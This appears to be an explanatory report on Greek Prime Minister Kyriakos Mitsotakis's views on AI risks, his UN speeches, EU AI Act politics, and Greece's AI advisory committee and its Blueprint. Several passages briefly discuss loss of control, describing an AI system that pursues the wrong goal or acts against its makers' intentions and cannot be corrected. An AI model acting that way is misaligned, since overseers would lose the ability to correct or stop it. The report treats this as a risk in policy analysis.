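# Kyriakos Mitsotakis on AI risks and Greece's national AI strategy

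## Who is Kyriakos Mitsotakis, and how did AI become one of his subjects?

Kyriakos Mitsotakis, born in Athens in 1968, leads New Democracy, the main centre-right party in Greece. He has been Prime Minister since July 2019, apart from one month between two elections in 2023. He began speaking regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) in the autumn of 2023. In September 2024 he warned of its dangers at the UN General Assembly's annual debate of national leaders, and he has called for binding international rules. His government meanwhile promotes AI in the economy, schools and the state, and signs agreements with the companies that build it.

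### Career

Mitsotakis earned his degrees in the United States: social studies at Harvard, international relations at Stanford, then an MBA at Harvard Business School, according to his official biography, the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Kyriakos Mitsotakis*. Linda Rottenberg, who now runs the entrepreneur-support network Endeavor, met him at Harvard, where both were studying philosophy and social theory. She reminded him of this on stage in Athens in 2025, at the start of the event recorded in the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Demis Hassabis* (2025).

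His first jobs were in finance and consulting in London, at Chase Investment Bank and McKinsey. *Kyriakos Mitsotakis*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, dates his return to Greece to 1997, when he joined Alpha Ventures as an investment officer. From 1999 he ran NBG Venture Capital, which invested in young companies for the National Bank of Greece. He resigned in April 2003 to go into politics and won a seat in parliament the next year. He had spent about six years investing in Greek companies before he held any public office, and he still uses investors' terms such as "start-ups", "ecosystems" and "talent".

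Before becoming prime minister, Mitsotakis held one ministry, administrative reform and e-government, from June 2013 to January 2015, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Kyriakos Mitsotakis*. Greece then depended on loans from its European partners and the International Monetary Fund, and his work included transferring and dismissing civil servants, as the creditors demanded. He became leader of New Democracy in January 2016 and won the election of July 2019. No party won a majority in the election of May 2023, and a senior judge, Ioannis Sarmas, headed a caretaker government until Mitsotakis returned to office on 26 June with 158 of the 300 seats.

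### The digital state after 2019

The new government of 2019 set up a Ministry of Digital Governance. Its minister until 2023 was Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who has degrees in computer science and political science, according to the European Commission's *Kyriakos Pierrakakis*. In March 2020, as the first pandemic lockdown began, the ministry opened gov.gr, a single website for dealings with the state, with about 500 services. Greeks who had usually queued at a counter for a certificate or a sworn statement could now log in with a tax-office password and download it. People took up the site largely because the lockdown had closed the counters.

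Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in September 2022, Mitsotakis also credited electronic transactions with reducing tax evasion. Unlike cash, a card payment leaves a record that the tax authority can compare with what the shop declares. In May 2026, on stage with the head of the voice-software company ElevenLabs, he called digitisation since 2019 a great success (*Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his conversation*, Greek Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

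That is a politician's verdict on his own record, though few Greeks who remember the counters would dispute the general direction. It also helps explain his approach to AI. He had seen software get results from an administration that decades of reform laws had hardly changed, and he seems to have seen AI as the next step in the same process.

In August 2022 the head of the National Intelligence Service and Mitsotakis's closest aide both resigned after it emerged that the service had tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who had become leader of the opposition party PASOK in December 2021. Mitsotakis had placed the service under his own office in 2019. He said that the tap was legal but wrong, and that he had not known about it. The episode is relevant to judging his assurances about the state's use of AI.

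### What Athens can decide, and what Brussels decides

A Greek prime minister with a majority in parliament can do a lot about AI. Through the ministries he directs, he decides what software the state buys, whether pupils work with chatbots, how hospitals and tax offices use their data, and where public money for computing goes. He picks his own advisers, and his majority can pass laws. Greece's Law 4961 of 2022 put duties on public bodies that use AI, two years before the European Union had an AI law.

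However, he cannot write separate Greek rules for the AI products that companies sell in Europe, because the EU sets those rules. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, amend and adopt it. To adopt market rules, the Council needs the votes of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Greece has a little over 2% of that population, so it needs allies to block a law. Mitsotakis also sits with the other national leaders in the European Council, which sets the EU's general direction but doesn't pass laws.

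The main law is the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do:

- It bans a short list of practices outright, among them scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' or pupils' emotions by machine, with narrow exceptions.
- It allows "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, grade students or assess asylum claims, on condition that their makers control the quality of the data, keep records and let a human being oversee the result.
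- It asks for openness elsewhere. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) has to label it.
- It leaves most other software, such as spam filters, alone.

The law sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Makers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models also have to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these duties itself. Member states supervise most of the rest of the law, so Greece has to name the authorities, staff them and set fines within European limits. A government that delays these steps can weaken enforcement in its own country even if it never opposed the law.

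The EU is also an important source of money for Greece. When Mitsotakis spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, his host said Greece had access to about 70 billion euros in EU funds.

The EU AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, but Greece can raise these at the UN Security Council, where it holds one of the ten elected seats for 2025 and 2026. The Council deals with threats to international peace, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Elected members can vote and propose subjects, particularly in the month when they chair the meetings, but only the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain have a veto. Since the United States and China are also the two leading AI powers, the Council is unlikely to bind either against its will. The seat mostly gives Greece a chance to be heard, as in September 2025, when it took part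 as a member in the Council's high-level debate on AI.

### The Google event of November 2023

On 30 November 2023, Mitsotakis appeared on stage at Google's celebration of its fifteen years in Greece with Yossi Matias, a vice president for engineering and research at the company, and Peggy Antonakou, its manager for Greece. The Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Yossi Matias* records his side of the exchange. He said early on that AI should fascinate any policymaker, both for the opportunities it offers and for the responsibility to manage its risks, and he continued to link the two for the rest of the evening.

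Mitsotakis began with the opportunities, "from the perspective of a politician". He had just set up a group of scientists to advise him, the High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, under Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He gave it three jobs: to bring AI into every area of public policy, to help businesses adopt it so that Greeks would be "producers and not just consumers of technology", and to contribute to European thinking on regulation. His examples included tax evasion, traffic lights, the early detection of skin cancer, and forecasts of wildfires and floods. Less than three months earlier, Storm Daniel had flooded the plain of Thessaly and killed 17 people.

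Asked how to control AI without hampering innovation, Mitsotakis answered, "I wish I had a clear answer to this". He praised the EU's data protection law and expected the AI Act, then still under negotiation, to keep Europe in the lead in regulation. At the UN's yearly climate conferences, he said, states make the promises and companies merely attend, but "in the case of AI, this will not work." He argued that a global regime would have to include the big technology companies and all the major powers. Otherwise, he said, democracies would restrict themselves while other governments used AI as a geopolitical tool, which he called the biggest danger.

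The first condition was already gaining support. Four weeks earlier, the British government had brought governments and AI companies together for a summit at Bletchley Park, though Greece did not individually sign the summit's declaration. The second condition is harder to meet, because if rules are safe only once every major power accepts them, any one of those powers can block them. Mitsotakis did not say how to get round this problem. In the same answer he commended the EU for going first, and he did not reconcile the two positions that evening.

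He also named risks closer to daily life. Many elections were due in 2024, and he worried that AI could now produce false text, images and voices that spread "like wildfire". The more recordings of his own speeches exist, he said, the better a fake of him becomes. He wondered how a teacher could tell whether a student's paper came from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. He also asked what happens to human abilities when machines take over the effort, recalling that he had crossed the United States thirty years earlier with only paper maps.

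Two of his questions were about rights: whether people should have a right to know if they are dealing with a human or a machine, and whether applicants are owed an explanation when software screens applications at a large firm. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act about nine days later. The final law requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it lets them ask for an explanation when a high-risk system has played a part in a decision that seriously affects them. So both issues were under discussion in Brussels when he spoke, and he was well briefed on them. He did not mention loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and cannot be corrected or stopped, or military uses as such.

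Speaking at a company's anniversary party, he ended by arguing that governments and technology companies need each other, and that politicians who do not understand how a language model works will overregulate out of fear. He has a point, but ignorance can just as easily lead a government to regulate too little or to take a company's word for what is safe, and he did not pursue that possibility.

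He had said that evening that Greece, given its classical philosophy, ought to become a world centre for thinking about the ethics of AI. In June 2024 he spoke at a conference on that subject in Athens, next to the site of Aristotle's school, as the Greek Prime Minister's Office records in *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the conference “The Lyceum Project”* (2024).

Most of his later public conversations on AI have resembled the Google event. He has usually spoken with an investor or the head of an AI company, and Endeavor's Greek branch has often been involved. At the GenAI Summit in November 2024, he discussed AI with Andreas Stavropoulos, who sat on the advisory committee and was also vice president of Endeavor Greece, according to the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos* (2024). Endeavor Greece is also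 a partner in the government's agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's announcement. Such hosts can get him to talk about growth and talent, but they have less reason to press him on what could go wrong.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- Autumn 2023: Mitsotakis sets up the advisory committee.
- 30 November 2023: He speaks at Google's anniversary event.
- 20 June 2024: He speaks at the conference on AI ethics and Aristotle in Athens.
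- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act comes into force.
- September 2024: He warns of the dangers of AI in the General debate.
- November 2024: The advisory committee publishes "A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation".
- 1 January 2025: Greece takes its seat on the Security Council.
- February 2025: At the AI Action Summit in Paris he meets Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and asks for a safety framework that does not hold back innovation, according to AMNA's *PM Mitsotakis meets with AI company leaders in Paris*, a report by the Greek state news agency.
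- 5 September 2025: The government signs its memorandum with OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's head, joins the event in Thessaloniki by video, as Pagenews (2025) reported.
- September 2025: Mitsotakis and Hassabis hold a public conversation in Athens. Later that month the Security Council debates AI.
- 24 November 2025: The government signs a memorandum with the French company Mistral AI, which the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Arthur Mensch* (2025) marks.
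- February 2026: At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi he meets Altman and the heads of Mistral AI and ElevenLabs, and presents Greece as a place to invest in AI infrastructure, according to Protothema's *Mitsotakis meets top AI leaders in New Delhi* (2026).
- May 2026: The government signs a memorandum with ElevenLabs.
- 16 July 2026: He discusses AI with the American investor Hemant Taneja on the Pnyx, the hill where the assembly of ancient Athens met, an evening that Endeavor Greece's *The Pnyx, Two and a Half Millennia Later* (2026) describes.
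- November 2026: Greece enters the last weeks of its Security Council term, which ends on 31 December.

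## What dangers does he see in AI, and which rules does he want?

### The first warning, in 2024

Mitsotakis first warned the UN General Assembly about AI in September 2024. He had not mentioned it in his General debate speech a year earlier. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 78th UN General Assembly* (Mitsotakis, 2023), he named climate change, migration and Russia's war in Ukraine among the world's main concerns, and also spoke about Turkey and Cyprus. The closest he came to AI was asking for better forecasting of floods and fires, both of which had struck Greece that summer.

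The last part of Mitsotakis's 2024 speech was about AI, and he started with its promise (United Nations, 2024). He said AI is a general technology, like steam or electricity, and will probably change the world more than the personal computer, the mobile phone or the web did. Steam spread across industries, and he expected AI to spread in the same way through science, medicine, climate policy and government.

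He then said that AI has the potential "to do extraordinary harm" and could become "a weapon of control" if it goes unchecked and malign actors get hold of it. His only example at this point was deepfakes and other misleading content, which are a real problem but a modest illustration of extraordinary harm. He did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons in that speech.

He was also worried about who builds the technology. He said a few companies have "more economic muscle" than most of the countries in the hall. Revenue and national output are different measures, but the comparison is fairly accurate in scale. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about 307 billion dollars in 2023, while the Greek economy produced roughly 240 billion. He added that those driving the technology "are not accountable", which was too sweeping even then, because the EU AI Act had come into force eight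 weeks earlier. He credited the EU with trying to fill the gap but thought it could not do so alone.

Mitsotakis argued that governments at least meet to compare their national contributions on climate change, but have no such framework for AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, had opened a binding treaty on AI for signature three weeks earlier, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. He was still right that no agreement covered the whole field, because China did not sign and the treaty leaves out national defence.

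As a remedy, Mitsotakis suggested that "we may need" a "COP for AI" eventually, in which technology companies would take part alongside governments. A COP, or conference of the parties, is the yearly meeting of the states in the UN climate convention. Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and reports on it, but faces no penalty for missing it. That makes it a weak model for controlling AI, and Mitsotakis had reason to know this, because a year before, at the same podium, he had complained that governments' actions never quite match their words. Including technology companies would address one fault he had pointed out at the Google event, where he said that they merely attend climate conferences. The companies could make their own promises, but they would not have to keep them.

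In the same speech he praised "Governing AI for Humanity", a report the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI had just published. The body's experts, appointed by the Secretary-General, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and help for poorer countries. They considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to propose one yet.

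### Children and the seat belt

Mitsotakis's sense of urgency came more from children's use of phones than from the future of AI. He said in 2024 that social media companies use AI to improve the algorithms that choose what a child sees next, so that the child stays online as long as possible and the company earns more. He blamed heavy use for depression, isolation, lost sleep and addiction. He said that campaigners had needed more than 25 years to get seat belts into cars despite clear evidence, and that governments were now making the same mistake with children and social media. He praised Australia's plan for an age limit, noted that Greece had just banned phones in schools, and threatened the companies with harsher rules if they did not put safety before profit.

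Mitsotakis went further in September 2025. In *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the 80th Session*, he called protecting children's mental health "the most urgent task". He described a "massive unsupervised experiment" on young brains and said scrolling is "addictive by design, not by accident". This time he also mentioned chatbots, and relayed parents' fear that their children will confide in one.

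The seat-belt comparison is persuasive, but it overstates what researchers know. Engineers could crash cars with and without seat belts and measure the difference. Most studies of social media find that heavy users are unhappier, but this could be because the platforms make them unhappy or because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Mitsotakis called the evidence "damning", but the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population. He only hinted at his better argument when he used the word "experiment": a company that tries out a product on children should have to show that it is safe, rather than leaving parents to prove that it is harmful.

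This is also where he has been most willing to act, even though the AI involved is years older than ChatGPT and comparatively simple.

### Concentrated wealth, work and machines that few people understand

At the Athens conference on AI ethics in June 2024, three months before his first UN warning about AI, Mitsotakis argued that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can imitate more and more of human intelligence, including music, painting and philosophical debate. According to the transcript from the Greek Prime Minister's Office, he said a few very large companies were developing it for profit, so they had every reason to move fast. He added that governments that treat AI as a weapon against their rivals have no reason to pause either.

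He also said AI should remain "a tool, not a colleague, not a friend, not a citizen". He worried that people who accept machines as independent beings might one day end up discussing a robot's right to vote. He doubted that people can trust a machine as they trust each other, because trust grows out of relationships.

By September 2025, his concern about the companies had become a concern about public order. Speaking with Demis Hassabis in Athens that month, he said that people who see no personal benefit from AI will become sceptical, and the Associated Press quoted him as calling "obscene wealth being created within very few companies" a recipe for social unrest. Later that month, at the UN, he listed four dangers of AI in the wrong hands and without safeguards: damage to children's mental health, disinformation, large-scale job losses, and immense power for a few multinational corporations.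 He expressed the same worry more gently in New Delhi in February 2026, asking for the gains from AI to be "broadly shared" (Mitsotakis, 2026, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ Speech at the “AI Impact Summit”*).

On the Pnyx in July 2026 he spoke of risks to work, social cohesion, education and human relationships, as News.gr's *Κυριάκος Μητσοτάκης στην Πνύκα* (2026) reported. He admitted that even a policymaker struggles to keep up with the pace of change. The same evening, he presented Greece as a place to test and produce new technology.

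In his UN speeches of 2024 and 2025, Mitsotakis described harm that comes from people, either malign actors who misuse AI or companies that chase profit. He did not name loss of control as a danger. He came closest to that subject at the ethics conference, where he said he did not believe in a future where machines "take over the world and eliminate all of us". But he was concerned that very few people understand how language models work inside, and he was not sure that even the scientists who build them fully grasp the implications. By contrast, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, had told the General Assembly in September 2023 that companies were trying to build AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

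Mitsotakis described much of the problem without concluding that people could lose control of AI. Researchers who fear that outcome usually start from the same two observations, that developers do not understand their systems well and that competition leaves them no time to learn more. An AI system that manages a power grid or writes software could pursue the wrong goal simply because its developers trained it badly and noticed too late.

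### AI and war

Mitsotakis spoke at a high-level UN Security Council debate on AI, held under South Korea's presidency. The written text, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech at the event*, is dated 24 September 2025. Greece had prepared for the debate in April by organising an informal Council meeting on AI with France and South Korea. In the speech, Mitsotakis described AI as a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and military uses. He said it can improve early warning of conflicts and speed up humanitarian relief, but can also spread disinformation, amplify cyberattacks and make escalation more likely.

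He compared the task to that of earlier generations, who built new institutions to govern nuclear energy, nuclear weapons and arms control. He did not describe the new "mechanisms" he wanted for AI. The existing efforts he praised, including two international summits on military AI and an American declaration on its responsible use, are not binding. The nuclear comparison is also limited in practice, because inspectors can weigh uranium and know roughly where to look for it, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it. Inspectors could count the specialised chips needed to train the largest models, but he did not discuss this.

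Mitsotakis then said in the speech that malign actors are "racing ahead", so Greece and its partners must invest in military AI too, always in line with international law and with human oversight. He insisted that he was not calling for an arms race. The written text, *Security Council High-Level Open Debate* (Mitsotakis, 2025), calls for "defensive and security applications", but the transcript of what he said has "defence and security applications", which could include weapons for attack. He may just have misread a word. He was now citing as a reason to invest the same rivalry that, a year earlier, he had said left governments no reason to pause. Given its neighbours, Greece can hardly ignore what other armies buy, but every government can make that argument, so his case for arming depends on rules that would restrain the others as well.

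### From a "COP for AI" to binding rules

In 2025 he welcomed two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, but neither can give orders to companies or states.

His demands have grown unevenly since then. Mitsotakis (2026), in *Speech by Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis at the AI Impact Summit*, closed with three conditions for AI to serve people, which were shared gains, a modernised state and trusted partnerships, but not regulation. Seven months later, in the General debate of September 2026, he asked for stricter regulation of AI, according to Δούνης (2026), in *Μητσοτάκης σε ΟΗΕ*. Cretalive's *Μητσοτάκης στη Γενική Συνέλευση του ΟΗΕ* (2026) summarised the passage as a warning about "ανεξέλεγκτη" AI. The Greek word can mean "unchecked"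 or "out of control", and the news site chose it, so it does not establish that he had begun to worry about loss of control. A few days later, in a weekly update after his trip to New York and San Francisco, he called for binding international regulation, as Carassava (2026) reported in *Mitsotakis Calls for Global AI Regulation*.

"Binding" is a much bigger request than a COP. It means a treaty or a body with legal powers, and states would have to accept limits they could not drop when a rival got ahead. In his September 2026 speech, Mitsotakis drew on a useful comparison while discussing another subject. He praised the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a success of international cooperation, with 172 parties according to the Greek text in TyposThes' *Μητσοτάκης στον ΟΗΕ* (2026). That treaty took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force. The United States and Turkey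 have never joined, and China joined but rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against it over the South China Sea. The treaty has still shaped how most states behave at sea. A treaty on AI might do as much, but the two leading AI powers would be the most likely to stay out or ignore it, and AI has changed more in three years than shipping did in those 21 years.

Foreign Minister Giorgos Gerapetritis made a more concrete proposal the same week, at an event on AI and security that Greece and India held alongside the General Assembly. He called for international rules on licensing, supervision and sanctions, and for an international body to monitor how AI develops (Κομνηνού, 2026, *Γεραπετρίτης στον ΟΗΕ*). He said technology can support human judgement but cannot replace human responsibility. He also warned against the "illusion" that those active in AI can regulate themselves (Παπαδόπουλος, 2026,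 *Γεραπετρίτης στον ΟΗΕ*).

These are the minister's words, and they go beyond what Mitsotakis asked for at the UN in 2024 and 2025. Licensing would be an especially large step, because a developer would need permission before building or releasing a system, as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. Under the EU AI Act, by comparison, the makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Gerapetritis would need to settle who grants the licence, what level of capability requires one, and what happens to a company whose home government refuses to cooperate.

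Greece would have a chance to raise these issues when it chaired the Security Council in October 2026. According to Δούνης, Mitsotakis told the General Assembly that Greece would treat maritime security as a high priority that month, including the challenges that new technologies create. Gerapetritis spoke about safer navigation and protecting critical infrastructure at sea at the Greek-Indian event, which had the same emphasis. Maritime security is a sensible place to start for a country with one of the world's largest merchant fleets, but it is very different from licensing the makers of language models.

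### His position in Europe

In the EU, Mitsotakis has pushed hardest for age limits. He proposed a "Digital Age of Majority", a common European age for access to digital platforms, and told the UN in September 2025 that 13 member states supported it and that the European Commission was examining it. Going through Brussels is practical because the Commission supervises the largest platforms under EU law, while a single member state has little power over a company based in Ireland. Greece also launched Kids Wallet, an app that gives parents controls over a child's phone and lets platforms check a user's age. In April 2026 he announced that Greece would bar children under 15 from social media from January 2027.

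He is more wary of regulation when it comes to AI and business. He told AI executives in Paris in February 2025 that safety rules should not hold back innovation, and the European Council, which decides by consensus, has supported two projects with similar aims. One is the 28th regime, an optional set of EU-wide company rules that firms could use instead of national ones. A Greek start-up with offices in Berlin and Madrid now has to deal with three systems of company law. Under the 28th regime it could use one, which would also make it easier to invest in. The other project is the simplification of EU digital law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Mitsotakis's remarks in Paris are consistent with both a delay and the law as it stood.

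Lighter rules in Europe can be compatible with binding global rules, depending on which European rules are relaxed. The best argument for this is that the two would apply to different companies. A treaty on dangerous AI would mainly concern the few firms that build the most powerful models, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The 28th regime has nothing to do with safety, and much of the paperwork under the AI Act falls on smaller companies that use AI to sort job applications or grade exams. The Commission's proposal kept the duty to test the most powerful models for serious risks. If restraint by Europe alone only moves development elsewhere, as Mitsotakis feared at the Google event, it makes sense to seek strict global rules while avoiding heavy rules that bind only Europeans.

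But the EU AI Act is the most complete binding AI law in any large market, and the EU's main argument in any negotiation is that such a law can work. A government that supports postponing the Act because competitors are moving faster accepts the reason the US and China would give for refusing a treaty. A treaty would also take years. In the meantime, Europeans would have weaker protection, including against software that wrongly rejects job applicants, a danger Mitsotakis himself has raised.

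The first argument is stronger for company law and for paperwork that protects nobody, but the second is stronger for the high-risk duties, because people need that protection whether or not China ever signs a treaty. In his speeches from 2023 to 2025, Mitsotakis does not call for relaxing the duties on the makers of the most powerful models. If he did, he would be removing rules at home while asking the world to adopt them.

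## What did his expert committee recommend, and what came of it?

Mitsotakis's press office announced the advisory committee on 19 October 2023 (Greek Reporter, 2023), and its members began meeting weekly before the end of the month. The Prime Minister's decision of 16 January 2024, published in the Government Gazette the next day, gave the committee its legal basis. It answers to the Prime Minister rather than to a ministry. He asked it to follow developments in AI, find the fields where Greece has an advantage, suggest how to combine ethical and legal rules with innovation, and draft guidelines for a long-term national strategy. He also wanted a framework to protect against the inequalities and dangers that AI could bring.

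The committee can only advise. It reports to the Prime Minister at intervals it chooses or when he asks, and its members work unpaid. Yannis Mastrogeorgiou, head of the Special Secretariat of Foresight, the government's long-term planning office, assisted the committee and coordinated work on the Blueprint.

### The members, and who was missing

Daskalakis studied engineering in Athens and earned his doctorate at Berkeley. He became known for his work on the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player in a game can do better by changing strategy alone. Economists often assume that markets settle into one. Daskalakis and two colleagues showed that there is probably no fast general method for computing one, so it isn't obvious how a market would find it. His honours include the International Mathematical Union's Rolf Nevanlinna Prize, according to the CVs in Greek City Times. He is also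 chief scientist of Archimedes, a publicly funded AI research centre in Athens.

Four of the other ten members worked on computing or data. The rest were two philosophers, a constitutional lawyer, a sociologist, the investor Andreas Stavropoulos, and Greece's ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares government policies. One of the philosophers, John Tasioulas, was the first director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and co-wrote the white paper of the Lyceum Project, the Athens conference where Mitsotakis spoke in June 2024. The computer scientist Ioannis Pitas left the committee in April 2024, seven months before its report came out, according to the report's Greek edition (High-Level Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2024).

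No trade union, teach' association, patients' group or digital-rights organisation had a seat.

The committee interviewed officials, researchers, start-up founders and executives of large companies, the same circles its members came from. Endeavor Greece and the Hellenic Federation of Enterprises helped it run two workshops for big firms. Two members had expertise in rights. The lawyer, Fereniki Panagopoulou, had spent eight years as an auditor at the data protection authority, and the sociologist, Charalampos Tsekeris, sat on the national human rights commission. But nobody on the committee represented the workers or pupils its proposals would affect.

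Some members also had a stake in the result. Daskalakis and Timos Sellis hold posts at Archimedes, and Vangelis Karkaletsis directs an institute at Demokritos, a state research centre. All three recommended more money for AI research, which might go to the places where they work. It would be hard to find qualified experts without such ties in a country this size. The committee could more easily have avoided using free technical and operational support from Accenture Greece, a consulting firm whose parent company sells AI projects to governments. The founding decision allowed for an outside consultant at no cost to the state, but paying a modest fee would have made the committee more independent.

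### A latecomer with talent abroad

*A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024), by Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Greece as a "relative latecomer" that needs a strategy with "leapfrogging potential". Its evidence of Greece's strengths is mostly about people. It reports that 11% of the European researchers whose work earned a talk at NeurIPS 2019, the field's leading conference, were of Greek origin. That figure was five years old when the report appeared, and it counts origin rather than residence, so it reflects brain drain as much as talent. The committee also pointed to small research offices of Tesla, Samsung and Meta, and to Signal Group, which it credited with more than half of the world market for AI shipping software.

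To assess Greece's weaknesses, the committee surveyed 21 AI start-ups with Greek operations or founders. They rated the supply of skilled people at 3.7 internationally and 2.5 in Greece. The other six factors, including funding, computing power and government policy, scored between 1.4 and 1.9 for Greece. The sample is small, and founders who complain about grants and expensive computing would benefit from more grants and cheaper computing. Still, the low scores fit what the committee found in the state, where ministries keep data in separate systems, health records are only partly digital, and emergency services don't systematically use the forecasting tools that Greek researchers have built.

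The committee saw an opportunity in the missing digital health records. A country without an old digital system can build one that suits AI from the start, without paying to keep an old one compatible. This is a good reason to design the new system carefully, but it gives less reason to expect a quick advantage, because a model cannot be trained on records that nobody digitised, and collecting new ones takes years.

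### Forty-eight proposals

The four main chapters contain 48 numbered proposals, 18 of them on innovation and business. They include a faster visa for technology workers, simpler tax breaks for people who move to Greece, cheaper computing for start-ups, and a government service to help large technology companies open research centres. Since Greece can't outspend bigger countries, the committee also wanted it to compete by applying the EU AI Act at the "more business-friendly end of the spectrum".

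Greece has less room for that than the committee implied, because the EU sets the duties. Greece can offer clear guidance and quick decisions. It can also run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision. The committee suggested using them for migration and border control, among other fields, though people at a border are badly placed to refuse an experiment. It also proposed "safe harbors" that would protect companies from liability when they test AI in real conditions. It wrote that the EU AI Act calls for these, but companies remain liable under the Act for damage they cause during such tests.

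The chapter on regulation is more protective. It calls for an independent AI supervisory authority within a year, rules on how AI developers may use copyrighted work, and early ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. It also cites an article co-written by Tasioulas to support the view that the EU AI Act may protect fundamental rights too weakly. The two chapters partly agree, since speed and clarity would serve both companies and citizens, but they disagree on liability, where protecting companies comes at the expense of the people harmed. Parliament responded with Law 5321 in 2026, after the committee's deadline. According to the OECD's policy database, the law designates the authorities that enforce the Act and sets up a sandbox and a register of AI systems.

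Daskalakis and colleagues proposed teaching AI at three levels. Every pupil would learn what AI does and where it goes wrong, interested pupils would learn to program it, and a few would study the mathematics. They were more cautious about using AI to teach. They wrote that its effects on learning and children's well-being are not well understood, so schools should test AI tutors before using them widely. Ten months later, the government signed its agreement with OpenAI.

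The longest chapter covers the state, from hospitals and courts to tax collection, defence and traffic lights. The first of its twelve guidelines for public projects is to check whether the project needs AI at all, which is good advice. Some of the ideas are cautious and practical, such as removing names from court decisions before training a model on them. Others needed more caution. The committee suggested automating the calculation of prison sentences to make them more uniform, but an error in the system could then affect every defendant. It also proposed that conscripts with AI training do their military service on technical projects, partly to give Greeks who study abroad one less reason to stay there.

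### Which risks it covers

The introduction names three dangers: greater inequality, social division and the erosion of democracy. The committee explains bias best. A diagnostic tool trained on western European patients may be less accurate for patients from south-eastern Europe, and a model trained on an extremist newspaper will tend to reproduce its views. Removing sensitive details such as ethnicity from the data is not enough to prevent bias, because other details, such as a postcode, can indicate them.

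The report gives two very different estimates of AI's effect on jobs. According to one chapter, AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and roughly half of those may see lower demand, lower wages or layoffs. According to another, which cites a Google study of Greece, 6% of jobs are at risk of partial or full displacement and 62% stand to benefit. The estimates measure different things, but a minister planning for retraining would need to know whether to prepare for 6% of workers or about 30%. The committee did not choose between them. Its main remedy is retraining, with incentives for workers and employers.

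To counter disinformation, the committee recommended rules for AI-generated content, money for detection tools, and more technical expertise at the broadcasting regulator. It also thought AI could help democracy, for instance by summarising thousands of citizens' comments on a draft law, as Taiwan has done with Pol.is. The committee acknowledged that researchers still need to establish how serious the threat to democracy is.

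The committee's plan does not discuss loss of control. It uses the word "existential" twice, both times about how much AI matters to Greece. The closest it comes is a guideline that people must be able to override an automated system and correct its mistakes. That is sound for a tax office, but it assumes that somebody will notice the failure and that the override will work. Researchers worried about advanced AI question both assumptions. The omission is understandable in a plan for a country that trains none of the leading models. But the decision that set up the committee also gave it the task of helping to shape Greek positions on European regulation, and the EU AI Act's testing duties cover loss of control. Mitsotakis wants binding world rules on AI and could have used the committee's advice on this subject.

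### Advice that others call a strategy

The committee presented its Blueprint to Mitsotakis on Monday 25 November 2024. Proto Thema's *Six flagship projects for Artificial Intelligence in Greece* reports that he spoke of smart regulation to protect children from social media and asked for a concrete implementation plan that would rank the recommendations and fit them to work already under way.

Others soon described the committee's study as Greece's national AI strategy. To Vima's *Greece launches Pharos AI Factory to boost innovation* refers to the flagships of "Greece's National AI Strategy", and the US International Trade Administration's *Greece National AI Strategy* mentions the strategy's "formal adoption" without naming a law or decision that adopted it. The government's own summary, the Special Secretariat of Foresight's *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (2024), calls the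 document the committee's study. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes it most accurately, as the "first phase" of establishing a national strategy.

The expert committee proposed a chief AI strategy officer in the Prime Minister's office, with enough authority to coordinate the ministries, and a separate office for data and AI to carry out the work. According to the OECD, the Ministry of Digital Governance does the coordinating instead. One ministry therefore has to persuade the others to share their data, which is the difficulty the committee wanted to avoid. The OECD also lists two of the government's own arrangements, a committee of ministers and a research lab called AI Politeia, among the bodies foreseen in the Blueprint, which mentions neither.

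Law 5321 is binding, but it puts a European law into effect. The government is not obliged to carry out the committee's other proposals, including the flagship projects.

### The six flagship projects

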